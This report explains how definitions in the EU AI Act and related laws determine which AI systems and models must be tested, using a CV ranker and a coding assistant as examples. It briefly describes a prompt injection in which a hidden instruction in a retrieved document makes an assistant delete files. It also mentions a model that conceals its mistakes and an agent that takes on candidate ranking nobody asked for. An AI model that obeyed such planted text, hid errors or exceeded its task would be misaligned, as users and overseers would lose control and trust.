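# How definitional wording in technical standards determines what AI systems must be tested for

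## How a definition leads to a required test

A technical standard is a document in which a committee of experts sets out how to build, measure or check a product. Product-safety law often states in general terms what a product must achieve and relies on standards for the details, including the tests. Both laws and standards begin by defining their main words and phrases, which are then called defined terms. In the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), many duties to test depend on a few defined terms, such as "AI model", "placing on the market", "substantial modification" and "serious incident". If legislators reword one of these definitions, a company can gain or lose a duty to test even if the testing rule itself stays the same.

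The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the fullest example. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Most of its duties fall on the provider, who develops an AI system (or commissions one) and supplies it under their own name. Fewer fall on the deployer, who uses the system under their own authority. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and applies its main testing and documentation duties to high-risk systems. Some systems, such as those that generate synthetic images, have transparency duties. The remaining systems, which are the large majority, have almost no duties under the Act.

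The Commission often cites software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of a high-risk system. A firm might, for instance, sell employers a tool that reads the CVs for a vacancy, compares them with the job description and returns a ranked list of applicants.

### From the definition to the risk class

The first step is to decide whether a tool is an "AI system". The EU AI Act defines this as a machine-based system that, for some objective, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as recommendations or decisions. A ranker trained on past hiring records does that. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience doesn't infer anything, so the Act doesn't cover it, however much harm the sorting does. Without the word "infers", the definition would include the spreadsheet. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification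 of high-risk AI systems*, a consultation draft from May 2026, makes the same point more generally, saying that not every automated decision-making system is an AI system. The draft isn't binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but it applies the Act's wording to a long list of specific tools, many of them for recruitment.

The Act applies to an AI system when someone places it on the EU market or puts it into service there. Putting into service includes supply for the provider's own use, so an employer that builds a ranker for its own personnel department is covered even if it never sells the system. A law that covered only placing on the market, which means the first supply for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, would probably miss that employer.

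An AI system within this scope can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through product law, if the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, that is covered by an EU law listed in Annex I of the Act and must be assessed by an outside body. A 2026 amendment reworded "safety component". The second is through Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The Commission can add or remove uses by a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. The recruitment tool is high-risk under the employment entry, which covers AI systems intended for the "recruitment or selection of natural persons", including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates.

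"Natural persons" are human beings, not companies. The definition therefore excludes a tool that ranks tenders from suppliers, even if it runs on the same model as a tool that ranks CVs, unless it in effect chooses among self-employed individuals. Without the word "natural", the definition would cover a lot of procurement software.

The European Commission's draft also considers several tools similar to the ranker. A tool that only recognises the information in incoming CVs and organises it in a database for recruiters to search falls within the listed use but is exempt, because Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems that perform a narrow procedural task or merely prepare an assessment. (The draft names the first ground but cites the letter of the second; the tool is exempt on either.) A tool that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker, who starts it and alone sees the output, is outside the listed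 use. But a tool that an employment agency uses to rank candidates or suggest vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk. The agency's tool and the jobseeker's differ in who controls their use, even though they could run the same model on the same CV and make the same mistakes.

A system that performs profiling cannot be exempted. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, for example to predict their performance at work. A small design change can therefore make a product high-risk. Adding a "match score" column to the database tool would do so, and adding a search box that returned CVs in order of fit arguably would too. A provider cannot avoid the classification by having a recruiter review every ranked list, because the European Commission treats human oversight as something the Act requires of high-risk systems. Splitting the ranker into modules that each look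 harmless does not avoid it either, since components configured together for a listed use count as one system.

A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider is also the first to judge which class applies. If it relies on an exemption, it must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

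Providers can influence their own testing duties by how they describe a system's intended use, but the European Commission sets some limits. Excluding recruitment in the terms of service does not exempt a provider whose advertising shows the tool ranking job applicants. An assistant marketed for every sort of task counts as intended for high-risk uses unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them. If the provider did exclude hiring and an employer turns the assistant into a CV ranker anyway, the employer can take on the provider's duties. National market surveillance authorities, which police products on sale, may re-examine a classification and fine a provider that chose the wrong one to avoid the rules. How well these limits hold will depend on how often the authorities check, which can't be predicted from the wording.

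### From the risk class to the test

Once the ranker is high-risk, its provider must meet the requirements in Chapter III of the Act. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union law that amended the Act in July 2026, these requirements address bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A provider can hardly show that a ranker is accurate without testing it. The amended Act, reproduced in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, requires the data sets for training, validation and testing to meet quality criteria. If a system's developers trained no model, the criteria apply only to the testing data.

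Bias testing is the clearest example of how a system's class determines which tests are required. To find out whether a ranker disadvantages applicants with disabilities, a provider may need sensitive personal data that privacy law normally bars it from using. The 2026 law permits this use under strict conditions, including for systems outside the high-risk class. For those systems, however, the permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction", according to the Future of Life Institute's text. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, so the maker of the ranker has to run the check, but it is optional for the maker of the exempt database tool.

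The legal requirements leave much open, including how accurate a ranker must be and at what. Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply the technical detail. The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment. Their joint committee JTC 21 drafts the standards, with Commission officials observing. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.

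That reference brings the presumption of conformity. A system that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. Providers can show compliance in another way, but they then lose the presumption. The definitions in a harmonised standard can therefore matter nearly as much as those in the law.

If a standard defined the accuracy of a tool that ranks job applicants as agreement with recruiters' past choices, a tool that reproduced the recruiters' prejudices would score well. If it defined accuracy as success in predicting job performance, the provider would need different data and a much longer trial. Either test would satisfy a law that required only "accuracy". The Commission asked for a new standard on quality management instead of using the existing international one, ISO/IEC 42001, because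 the goals and definitions in ISO/IEC 42001 do not fit the Act. The new standard appeared in October 2026. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025) described the other standards as still in development.

The ranker must also pass a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements, before it goes on sale. An outside organisation, called a notified body, carries out this assessment for some products. Outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems among the uses in Annex III, according to the preamble to the European Union's 2026 law. The provider of a CV ranker does its own assessment, so the same firm states the ranker's purpose, judges its class, runs the tests and declares the result, and the authorities may check afterwards.

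### Four kinds of defined term

The terms in this chain serve four purposes. Some, such as "AI model", "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model", name the thing to test. An AI model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, while an AI system is one or more models with the interfaces and other parts that let them act on an environment. A test of the ranker's model might compare its scores with some reference, while a test of the whole system would also cover the software that extracts text from the CVs. Even if the model is perfectly fair, the ranker can still fail applicants whose CV layout the extraction software garbles. "Intended purpose" belongs with these terms because the Act classifies a system together with its stated use.

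The terms "placing on the market" and "putting into service" determine when duties begin. The ranker must meet the requirements by then, even if no employer has used it yet. The terms also determine which systems the high-risk rules cover. Those rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. Because the standards and the national authorities were late, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A system already on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

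The definition of "already on the market" therefore has financial consequences for providers. The European Union decided that a type and model is on the market once its first unit is. A provider that lawfully sells one copy of its ranker in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers for years without the high-risk tests, as long as it doesn't change the design. If legislators had counted each copy from its own date of sale, every copy sold from 2 December 2027 would have needed those tests.

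The definitions of "substantial modification" and "serious incident" determine what a provider must do after release. A substantial modification is an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose, and it requires a new assessment. If the provider retrains its applicant ranker every month on the latest hires, the breadth of this definition determines whether it must assess the ranker once or twelve times a year. A serious incident is an event that leads to one of the harms listed in the law, and the provider must report it. If the ranker passes over older applicants for a year without anything that looks like an accident, the wording of that list determines whether the provider must report it.

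"Risk", "accuracy" and "robustness" name properties to measure. Redefining one of them changes what a provider must test for, but not the duty to test. The change is hard to notice from outside because the provider goes on testing and filing its documents as before. If "robustness" meant only that a system behaves steadily when a file is damaged, no provider would need to check whether an applicant drops twenty places in a ranking after describing the same experience in different words.

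### What each kind of evidence can prove

The case of the CV ranker rests on a close reading of the legal text, which shows what the text requires and where a different word would produce a different duty. Such a reading cannot show that any provider has tested anything, least of all under the Annex III rules, which do not apply before December 2027. Even after that date, the public record will be incomplete. The EU database will have an entry for the CV organiser, whose provider claims an exemption, but the Act does not require one for the jobseeker's tool, which falls outside the listed use.

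Drafting records, meaning the successive versions of a law or standard and the comments on them, show that people with a stake in the outcome cared about a word, and sometimes why. They are good evidence of a definition's intended effects but poor evidence of its actual effects. Studies in which firms, lawyers or software tools classify AI systems test whether a definition can be applied consistently. Where competent readers disagree about a term, similar products will end up with different testing duties. However, survey respondents face no consequences for their answers, and a firm with a product to launch may read the same words differently.

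Incident reports come closer to what happens in use, but they include only events that meet the definition of an incident. If reports rise after the definition is reworded, harm may have increased, or the new wording may just cover more events. The best sources on conduct over a long period are road vehicles and medical devices. Regulators have applied defined terms in both fields for decades, and recalls, approvals and investigations document what manufacturers tested and what they left out. Only data of this kind can show that a definition decided whether a test took place. Applying the result to AI also requires an argument by analogy, which is stronger for some systems than for others.

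## Reading the legal texts: what counts as a model, and when it counts as released

The CV ranker in the previous section was an AI system, and its tests followed from its intended purpose. Many such systems run on a general-purpose AI model that another company trained, and the EU AI Act gives that company its own duties. These depend on how capable the model is, however it is used. The heaviest duties, which include evaluating the model, fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The Act's wording leaves room for dispute about where the model stops and the product around it starts, which determines what such a provider has to evaluate. It also leaves room for dispute about what counts as release, which determines when the duty begins to apply.

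### The compute criteria

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as an AI model that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can form part of many different systems. The definition leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. No article defines "AI model" itself. Recital 97, in the preamble, comes closest. It describes models as essential components of systems and explains that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

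Engineers have no agreed way to measure "significant generality". The European Commission decided that it couldn't draw up a workable list of capabilities, so its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use training compute instead, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, including code and speech, or turn text into images or video. The consultation paper had proposed 10²², according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples came from academic and non-profit groups that had trained them only for research. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave 10²³ as the threshold.

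By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one) of training data. A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, since 10²³ ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³. A model with a hundred billion parameters reaches 10²⁵ FLOP on the same data.

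The higher threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, is in the Act itself. The law presumes that a model above it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so presents systemic risk. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, and must conduct and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists these duties alongside risk assessment, incident reporting and cybersecurity. A provider whose model falls between the two thresholds normally has to document how it tested the model and what it found, but the Act doesn't specify what to test. Providers that release such a model under a genuinely free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation requirement.

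The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, has less legal force than the higher one because it comes from non-binding guidelines. For unusual models, it is overridden by the wording of the definition, which sets no numerical test. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it generates text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it can do well. In exceptional cases, a model below 10²³ FLOP can be general-purpose if it is versatile enough.

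At 10²⁵ FLOP, the burden of proof is on the provider. It can present benchmark results to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, and that argument may become easier as other models overtake it. It cannot argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. The European Commission treats those measures as part of the provider's response to the risk, so they don't take a model out of the class, and a provider with a good output filter must still evaluate the underlying model.

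### One model from pre-training onwards

Developers usually keep changing a model after pre-training, the initial training run on a large body of data. They fine-tune it, compress it and release new versions every few months. The European Commission counts all of this as one model, whose lifecycle begins with pre-training and includes everything the same provider later does to it. Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider in its own right only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses a third of the original training compute.

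This reading can determine whether a model reaches the threshold. Suppose a company spends 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on pre-training and another 3 × 10²⁴ on later training. The total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ exceeds the threshold, so the company must notify the European Commission and evaluate the model. If the law treated the two stages as separate models, neither would reach the threshold. The Commission therefore expects providers near the threshold to keep counting compute throughout the model's life.

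Treating a new version as the same model also affects how often the provider tests. The provider assesses the model continuously instead of starting over with each version, and runs fuller evaluations at regular intervals and before important decisions. That could mean more testing than a single check at launch, or less than a full check of every version, depending on which decisions the provider regards as important.

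What counts as the same model also affects deadlines. The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, but models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's definition, a company that released a model in June 2025 and has fine-tuned it ever since still has the same model, so it can argue that even a version released in late 2026 has the later deadline. If each version were a new model, that version would have had to comply on release.

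Providers can show that they meet the duties by following a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission notes that the code's Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) concerns only the few providers of models with systemic risk. Under this chapter, a model gets lighter treatment if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Broadly, the reference model must already have been through the Code's process or have an accepted safety record, and the provider must know it well. The newer model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks of dangerous capability, and the provider must have no reason to expect new kinds of risk from it.

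A model that qualifies doesn't need evaluation by independent outsiders, as the encyclopaedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Its provider also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and model report, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework for companies. It has a section on such models, so companies that adapt it will have the rule in their procedures from the start.

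There is a sensible case for this, since repeating an expensive outside evaluation on a slightly weaker model would reveal little. But the provider makes the comparison, and benchmarks capture some differences better than others. Two models may score alike on questions about pathogens even though one is much more likely to conceal its mistakes. The Code's other conditions are meant to catch such a difference, but they can do so only if the provider knows about it or could reasonably foresee it, and a large part of an outside evaluator's job is to find differences like this.

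### Where the model stops

Neither the compute criteria nor the lifecycle rule settles which parts of a product belong to the model. To find out whether anyone had settled this, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. After removing duplicates, they screened 896 records and included 37 studies. They also searched by hand through more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents, mainly on the EU, the United States and China. The two searches produced 83 definitions of an AI system or a related term but only 43 of an AI model, many of which merely described the model as part of a system.

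Most of the official definitions derive from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, in which a model is an agent's knowledge of how the world works. The agent uses this knowledge to predict what an action would lead to, and another part of the agent chooses the action. An expert group at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, adapted this scheme in 2019 and called a model an "actionable representation" of the system's environment. In 2022 the OECD widened the term "AI model" to include the part that chooses the action. By 2024 its explanatory memorandum described a model in five ways, including as a representation, as a function from inputs to outputs and as the core component that makes inferences. The OECD acknowledged that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist" and left questions of liability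 to others.

The EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard on AI terminology, refers to the OECD's work when it sets out the stages of a system's life, but its definition of a model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" comes from older ISO standards. The idea that definitions passed from textbook to OECD to standard and statute is therefore more accurate for "system" than for "model".

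The choice between "representation" and "component" matters for testing. The obvious way to test a representation is to compare it with the thing represented, as a forecaster compares a weather model with the weather. A language model fresh from pre-training does represent its training text in some sense. Fine-tuning then makes it a less faithful copy, for instance by making it less offensive than the internet, and a more useful assistant. A test of fidelity would mark the improvement as a defect. Sun and colleagues therefore drop representation and define the two terms for present-day neural networks like this:

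- An AI model is the trained parameters and their architecture, meaning the computational specification needed to use those parameters for inference.
- An AI system is one or more AI models, an interface that takes inputs from an environment and delivers outputs to it, and the configuration that connects these and any other components.

The first definition is based on the OECD's 2024 text, which suggests that a part belongs to the model if it is a core component for making inferences, training changes its parameters, and those parameters usually stay fixed after deployment. The definition reduces these criteria to two: the part must be a component of the system and must consist of trained parameters. It also includes the architecture, since parameters can't compute anything without a specification of how to use them.

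This definition is very useful because an inspector could apply it from the technical documentation. However, it has no legal force and covers only neural networks. The search relied largely on English-language sources, and some paywalled standards were available only in extracts. Other lawyers and engineers were not asked to apply the definition, so nobody yet knows how often two readers would reach the same answer.

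### A coding assistant, part by part

Suppose one company, the developer, trains a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A second company, the vendor, uses it over the internet to run a coding assistant. The vendor adds a system prompt (instructions sent with every request), a database of the customer's code and documents that the assistant retrieves passages from, filters that block some inputs and outputs, and tools for editing files and running commands. The table applies Sun and colleagues' definitions to these parts. Its last column assumes that the vendor sells the assistant for ordinary programming.

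| Part | Model or system? | Which evaluation duty reaches it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with any trained adapter attached to them | Model | The developer's duty to evaluate the model, including adversarial testing |
| System prompt | System | None on the vendor |
| Retrieval database | System, if built into the product | None on the vendor |
| Filters made of fixed rules | System | The developer's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk, if the developer supplies them; otherwise none |
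| Filters trained on data | Unclear | The same as for fixed rules, unless they count as part of the model |
| Tools | System, though the limits are unsettled | None on the vendor; the developer must consider systemic risks from the model's use |

The vendor's column is nearly empty because programming isn't among the uses listed in Annex III. If the vendor advertised the assistant for scoring programmers' performance, it would become a high-risk system under the employment entry, even if its prompt, database and tools didn't change. The requirements on accuracy, robustness and data would then apply to the whole system.

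That leaves a gap in the ordinary case. If a document in the database contains a hidden instruction to delete files and the assistant obeys it, the failure involves the weights, the database and the tool that deletes files. The developer may have tested its model against such attacks, but it hasn't seen this vendor's database or permissions, and the Act doesn't require the vendor to test the combination. The vendor may do so anyway, for commercial reasons or because of other laws.

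Filters are the hardest part to classify as model or system. Sun and colleagues allow in one passage that a trained filter may belong to the model, since it consists of trained parameters, but in another they treat output filters as system components. Their own rule for joining several trained parts could resolve this. Under that rule, the parts form one model if they produce a single inference together and cannot do so separately. A filter that can run alone would then be a second, smaller model inside the same system.

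What counts as a model matters in practice because companies sell models bundled with other components, such as safety filters. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but has used "system card" since GPT-4, while Google's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering. Testing the bundle shows a developer what its customers will encounter, but it shows less about what a thief could do with the weights alone, or what people could do with an open model after leaving the filters off. Evaluation reports therefore need to state which components were switched on. Some researchers have proposed that providers declare the boundaries of their models in advance. This would help readers of such reports, but it would also let each provider choose what gets tested.

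Courts and regulators have had to draw similar lines. Sun and colleagues discuss the Chinese companion app AlienChat. In September 2025, a Shanghai court convicted its two developers of producing obscene material for profit. The developers argued that the explicit content came from the language model they had licensed, but the court looked at how they had rewritten the system prompt and configured the safety limits. In the United States, a settlement between the facial recognition company Clearview AI and the American Civil Liberties Union restricted access to the company's database of faces but did not restrict its algorithm. When Italy's data protection authority halted ChatGPT in 2023, its order applied to the service, although part of the complaint concerned personal data used to train the underlying model. None of these cases arose under the AI Act, but they show that the same product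 can look lawful or unlawful depending on which layer an authority examines.

### When a model counts as released

A model is on the market from the time it is first supplied commercially in the EU, even if it is free. The European Commission's examples include access through a programming interface, a download, a chatbot on a website and a copy on one customer's own computers. The definition sets no minimum number of users and doesn't mention a launch announcement.

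Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption ends at release, so a company cannot extend it by calling a release a test. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Act has separate rules for such tests of high-risk systems.

On balance, the Act's wording supports treating a model as released when it appears on a public comparison site. Visitors to these sites send a request to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and developers use the votes to judge models before launch, often under codenames. If people in the EU can use the site, the developer has supplied a model for use there, even if visitors pay nothing. The developer could argue that visitors are in effect its testers, but they also come to get answers, and the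 developer has no control over what they ask. It could also argue that the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark", which a codename arguably is not. This argument is weaker because it would let any company avoid the duties by staying anonymous, and a court would probably reject it.

In an A/B test, a company gives a random share of its users a new version and compares the results. Whether this counts as a release depends more on the lifecycle rule than on the size of the share. If the new version comes from the same pre-training run as the old one, the model is already on the market and the test isn't a new release, though the duty of continuous assessment still applies. If it comes from a new run, it is released as soon as one EU user receives it, even if 99% of users still have the old model.

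Private previews for selected customers also count, since supplying a model to even one business under contract is supply in the course of a commercial activity. Giving a model to a specialist firm to look for faults is different. The *Blue Guide*, the European Commission's handbook on EU product rules, treats the transfer of pre-production units for testing as part of manufacture, and the Commission tells readers to interpret its examples in line with that handbook. Many previews involve both supply and testing, and a customer that reports bugs while using the model for paid work is hard to describe as only a tester.

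A company can also keep a preview out of the EU. If the company clearly rules out distribution and use on the EU market, but a customer still builds the model into a product sold there, the European Commission would treat the customer as the model's provider. The customer would then take on the provider's duties, though it may know little about how the model was made.

### Use inside the company

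The most disputed case is a model that never leaves the company that trained it. Internal use can be permanent or brief. OpenAI's staff, for example, could use GPT-4 for about six months before the public could. Pistillo's *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (2025) gives the fullest analysis of whether internal use counts as release, and describes the question as open. In June 2026, CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, still listed it in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) among the questions the coming guidelines should answer.

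For AI systems, there is a strong case that the Act covers internal use. The definition of "putting into service" includes "own use in the Union", which does not exclude use by a developer's own staff. The Act also covers deployers in the EU, such as a laboratory with a Dublin office whose engineers use an internal coding agent. It applies to a company outside the EU as well if people use the system's output in the EU, for instance when a team in California sends an internal system's research results to colleagues in Paris.

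However, a system can be covered without having to be tested. Neither an internal coding agent nor the vendor's assistant is a high-risk system, so these routes alone require hardly any testing. The duty to evaluate applies to models, for which the wording is narrower. Article 2(1)(a) covers providers "placing on the market or putting into service" AI systems, but only those "placing on the market" general-purpose models. The amended Act keeps that difference, as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026).

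Pistillo offers two arguments that a model used internally can count as placed on the market. The first reads "placing on the market" broadly. Supply can be free of charge, and other EU texts treat use in a company's own business as commercial activity, so making a model available to one's own employees might qualify. Pistillo admits that this reading strains the ordinary meaning of the phrase and leaves "putting into service" with little to add. The second argument, which Pistillo finds more persuasive, relies on recital 97, which says that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market. Companies seldom use bare weights internally, and connecting them to tools, files and permissions creates a system.

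The argument against counting internal use as release also draws on recital 97, which exempts a provider's own model if it serves only "purely internal processes". Those processes must not be "essential" to anything the provider supplies to third parties, and they must not affect people's rights. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for research and development before release. Recitals guide interpretation but cannot create a duty that the articles lack, so an argument that relies on recital 97 to bring a model into scope is weaker than one based on an article. Companies have to run a model to evaluate it, so if every internal run counted as release, they could not evaluate a model before releasing it.

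Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, answers the last point by reading Article 2(8) as covering only the period before any deployment, internal or external. The exemption would then cover experiments and training but not use of the finished model. Article 2(6) also exempts AI that a company develops and puts into service specifically and solely for scientific research and development. A general model that also drafts contracts for the legal department would not qualify.

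Much then depends on the meaning of "essential". The duties plainly don't cover a model that summarises meeting minutes, but they do cover one that runs fraud checks for a payment service. The contested case is a model that helps design its successor. It serves no customer today, but a product released in two years may be impossible to build without it. This use also worries safety researchers most, because it could speed up AI progress beyond what people can supervise. The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. If the Act doesn't reach internal use, a company must look for that ability in the models it sells, but need not do so in a stronger model that it keeps for its own researchers.

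The gap is narrower for models intended for public release. Companies that sign the Code commit to assessing systemic risk throughout a model's lifecycle, including development before release, and the duty to notify the European Commission can arise before training ends. For a model that its owner never means to release, the most defensible reading is that the evaluation duty begins when customers depend on the model's work or when it affects people's rights, which is close to the Commission's own example of internal processes. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether research on the next model ever meets that condition.

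### "Deploy" in California and New York

American state laws use "deploy" for release. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines it as making a frontier model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Supplying the model mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate it doesn't count, so a trial by an outside testing firm isn't deployment, while a preview for paying customers is. Whether supplying a model to a comparison site counts would depend on the developer's primary purpose, so California's definition leaves more room for such trials than the EU's.

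California doesn't count use by the developer's own staff as deployment either, but as Pistillo points out, SB 53 expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models. Because this duty is separate from the definition of deployment, California avoids most of the argument over recital 97. The duty covers only catastrophic risk and largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer.

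New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, defined "deploy" to include simply using a frontier model, except for training, development, evaluation or compliance with the law. A company that gave an untested model to its own accountants would have deployed it, and would first have needed a safety protocol. Amendments made in 2026, effective from January 2027, brought the act's wording close to California's. Under the amended definition, a company deploys a model when it supplies it to somebody else, so giving it to its own accountants no longer counts.

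## Reading the legal texts: when a changed system must be assessed again

A provider's testing duties continue after it releases a high-risk system. Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after every "substantial modification", because the Act treats the modified system as a new one.

### The definition in Article 3(23)

Article 3(23) defines when a change made to an AI system after its release is substantial. The change must be "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", and it must either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

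It isn't obvious what it means to "affect" compliance. CERRE reads the word broadly, to include changes that make a system meet the requirements "to a different degree". An improvement can therefore count, such as retraining that makes a CV ranker more accurate for older applicants. A narrower reading, covering only changes that make the system break the rules, would add little, because providers aren't allowed to supply such a system anyway. Under CERRE's reading, the provider has to test whether a change affected accuracy or bias before deciding whether to reassess the system.

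The requirements also include human oversight. An employer that stops having recruiters review the ranked lists may therefore affect compliance without changing the software, though it could argue that it hasn't changed the "AI system". CERRE wants official guidance to cover such organisational changes, along with changes to the model, the surrounding system and safeguards such as output filters.

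Article 43(4) has a special rule for systems that keep learning after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A ranker that adjusts its scores according to which applicants recruiters interview can therefore keep learning without a new assessment, as long as it stays within the limits set in the risk assessment. For other systems, the Act requires only that a change be "foreseen or planned", which is a looser condition because a provider can foresee that customers will change a setting without working out what the change will do.

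### Who becomes the provider

The company that changes a system is often not the one that built it. The newsletter datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, lists the three ways another party can take on the provider's duties under Article 25(1): putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk.

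An employer that substantially modifies a vendor's ranker must therefore assess a product it didn't design, possibly without having seen the training data. Article 25(2) requires the original provider to help with information and technical access, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made breaches of this duty subject to fines. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE points out that a similar duty on component suppliers, in Article 25(4), has no such exemption. CERRE also found no direct duty on the modifier to tell the original provider about the change, and a company that supplies its system over the internet may have no other way of finding out.

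These rules are hard to apply to general-purpose assistants because they have no first assessment to serve as a baseline. In one of CERRE's examples, a company licenses an assistant for all its employees. Human resources staff use it to summarise CVs, and some begin using it to compare candidates' skills and degrees systematically. If this use changes the assistant's purpose, even though nobody decided to build a recruitment tool, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to test it. Otherwise it has no such duty. An AI agent that plans its own work could start comparing candidates as part of a broader task without anyone asking it to.

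### Older and parallel definitions

The AI Act's concept of substantial modification comes from general EU product law. The 2022 edition of the European Commission's *Blue Guide* sets three criteria, all of which a change must meet to count as substantial. The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of software and connected devices, has its own definition, as does the Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027.

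| Text | Must the change be unforeseen? | What must it affect? | Is a new purpose enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide | Yes, in the first risk assessment | Performance, purpose or type, and also the kind of hazard or the level of risk; someone must then supply the product or put it into service | No |
| AI Act | Yes, in the first conformity assessment | Compliance or purpose | Yes |
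| Cyber Resilience Act | The definition doesn't require it | Compliance or purpose | Yes |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes, by the manufacturer | Safety, through a new hazard or a higher risk that calls for new protective measures | No |

Under the Blue Guide, a change that only lowers a known risk doesn't make a product new. The AI Act has no such exception, so as written it requires reassessment more often. However, the Blue Guide allows manufacturers to skip tests of anything the change didn't affect. If a ranker starts using a new source of data, its maker might have to repeat the accuracy and bias tests but not all the security tests.

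AI in machinery shows how much the choice of definition can matter. The European Union's 2026 law removed machinery from the AI Act's main high-risk rules, including Article 43(4). The European Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028, but Article 43 is not on the list of articles those requirements must reflect. Suppose a manufacturer retrains the vision system that stops a robot arm when a person comes near, and the error rate changes. This change would probably be substantial under the AI Act's definition unless the manufacturer had planned it. Under the machinery definition, it would be substantial only if it created a hazard or raised a risk enough to require new protective measures.

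The Cyber Resilience Act's definition is closest to the AI Act's, and the European Commission issued guidance on it in July 2026. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that an update is substantial if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects compliance. Under an earlier draft of the guidance, which CERRE discusses, the test was whether an update creates risks that the original assessment did not anticipate, for example by enabling new kinds of attack. That test brought back the condition about foreseen changes, which the Cyber Resilience Act's definition leaves out.

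Manufacturers must also test their products regularly throughout the support period, which normally lasts at least five years, and check whether new threats require new tests. Testing therefore depends less on what counts as a substantial modification than it does under the AI Act. The AI Act requires providers to monitor their systems after release but doesn't prescribe regular retesting in the same way.

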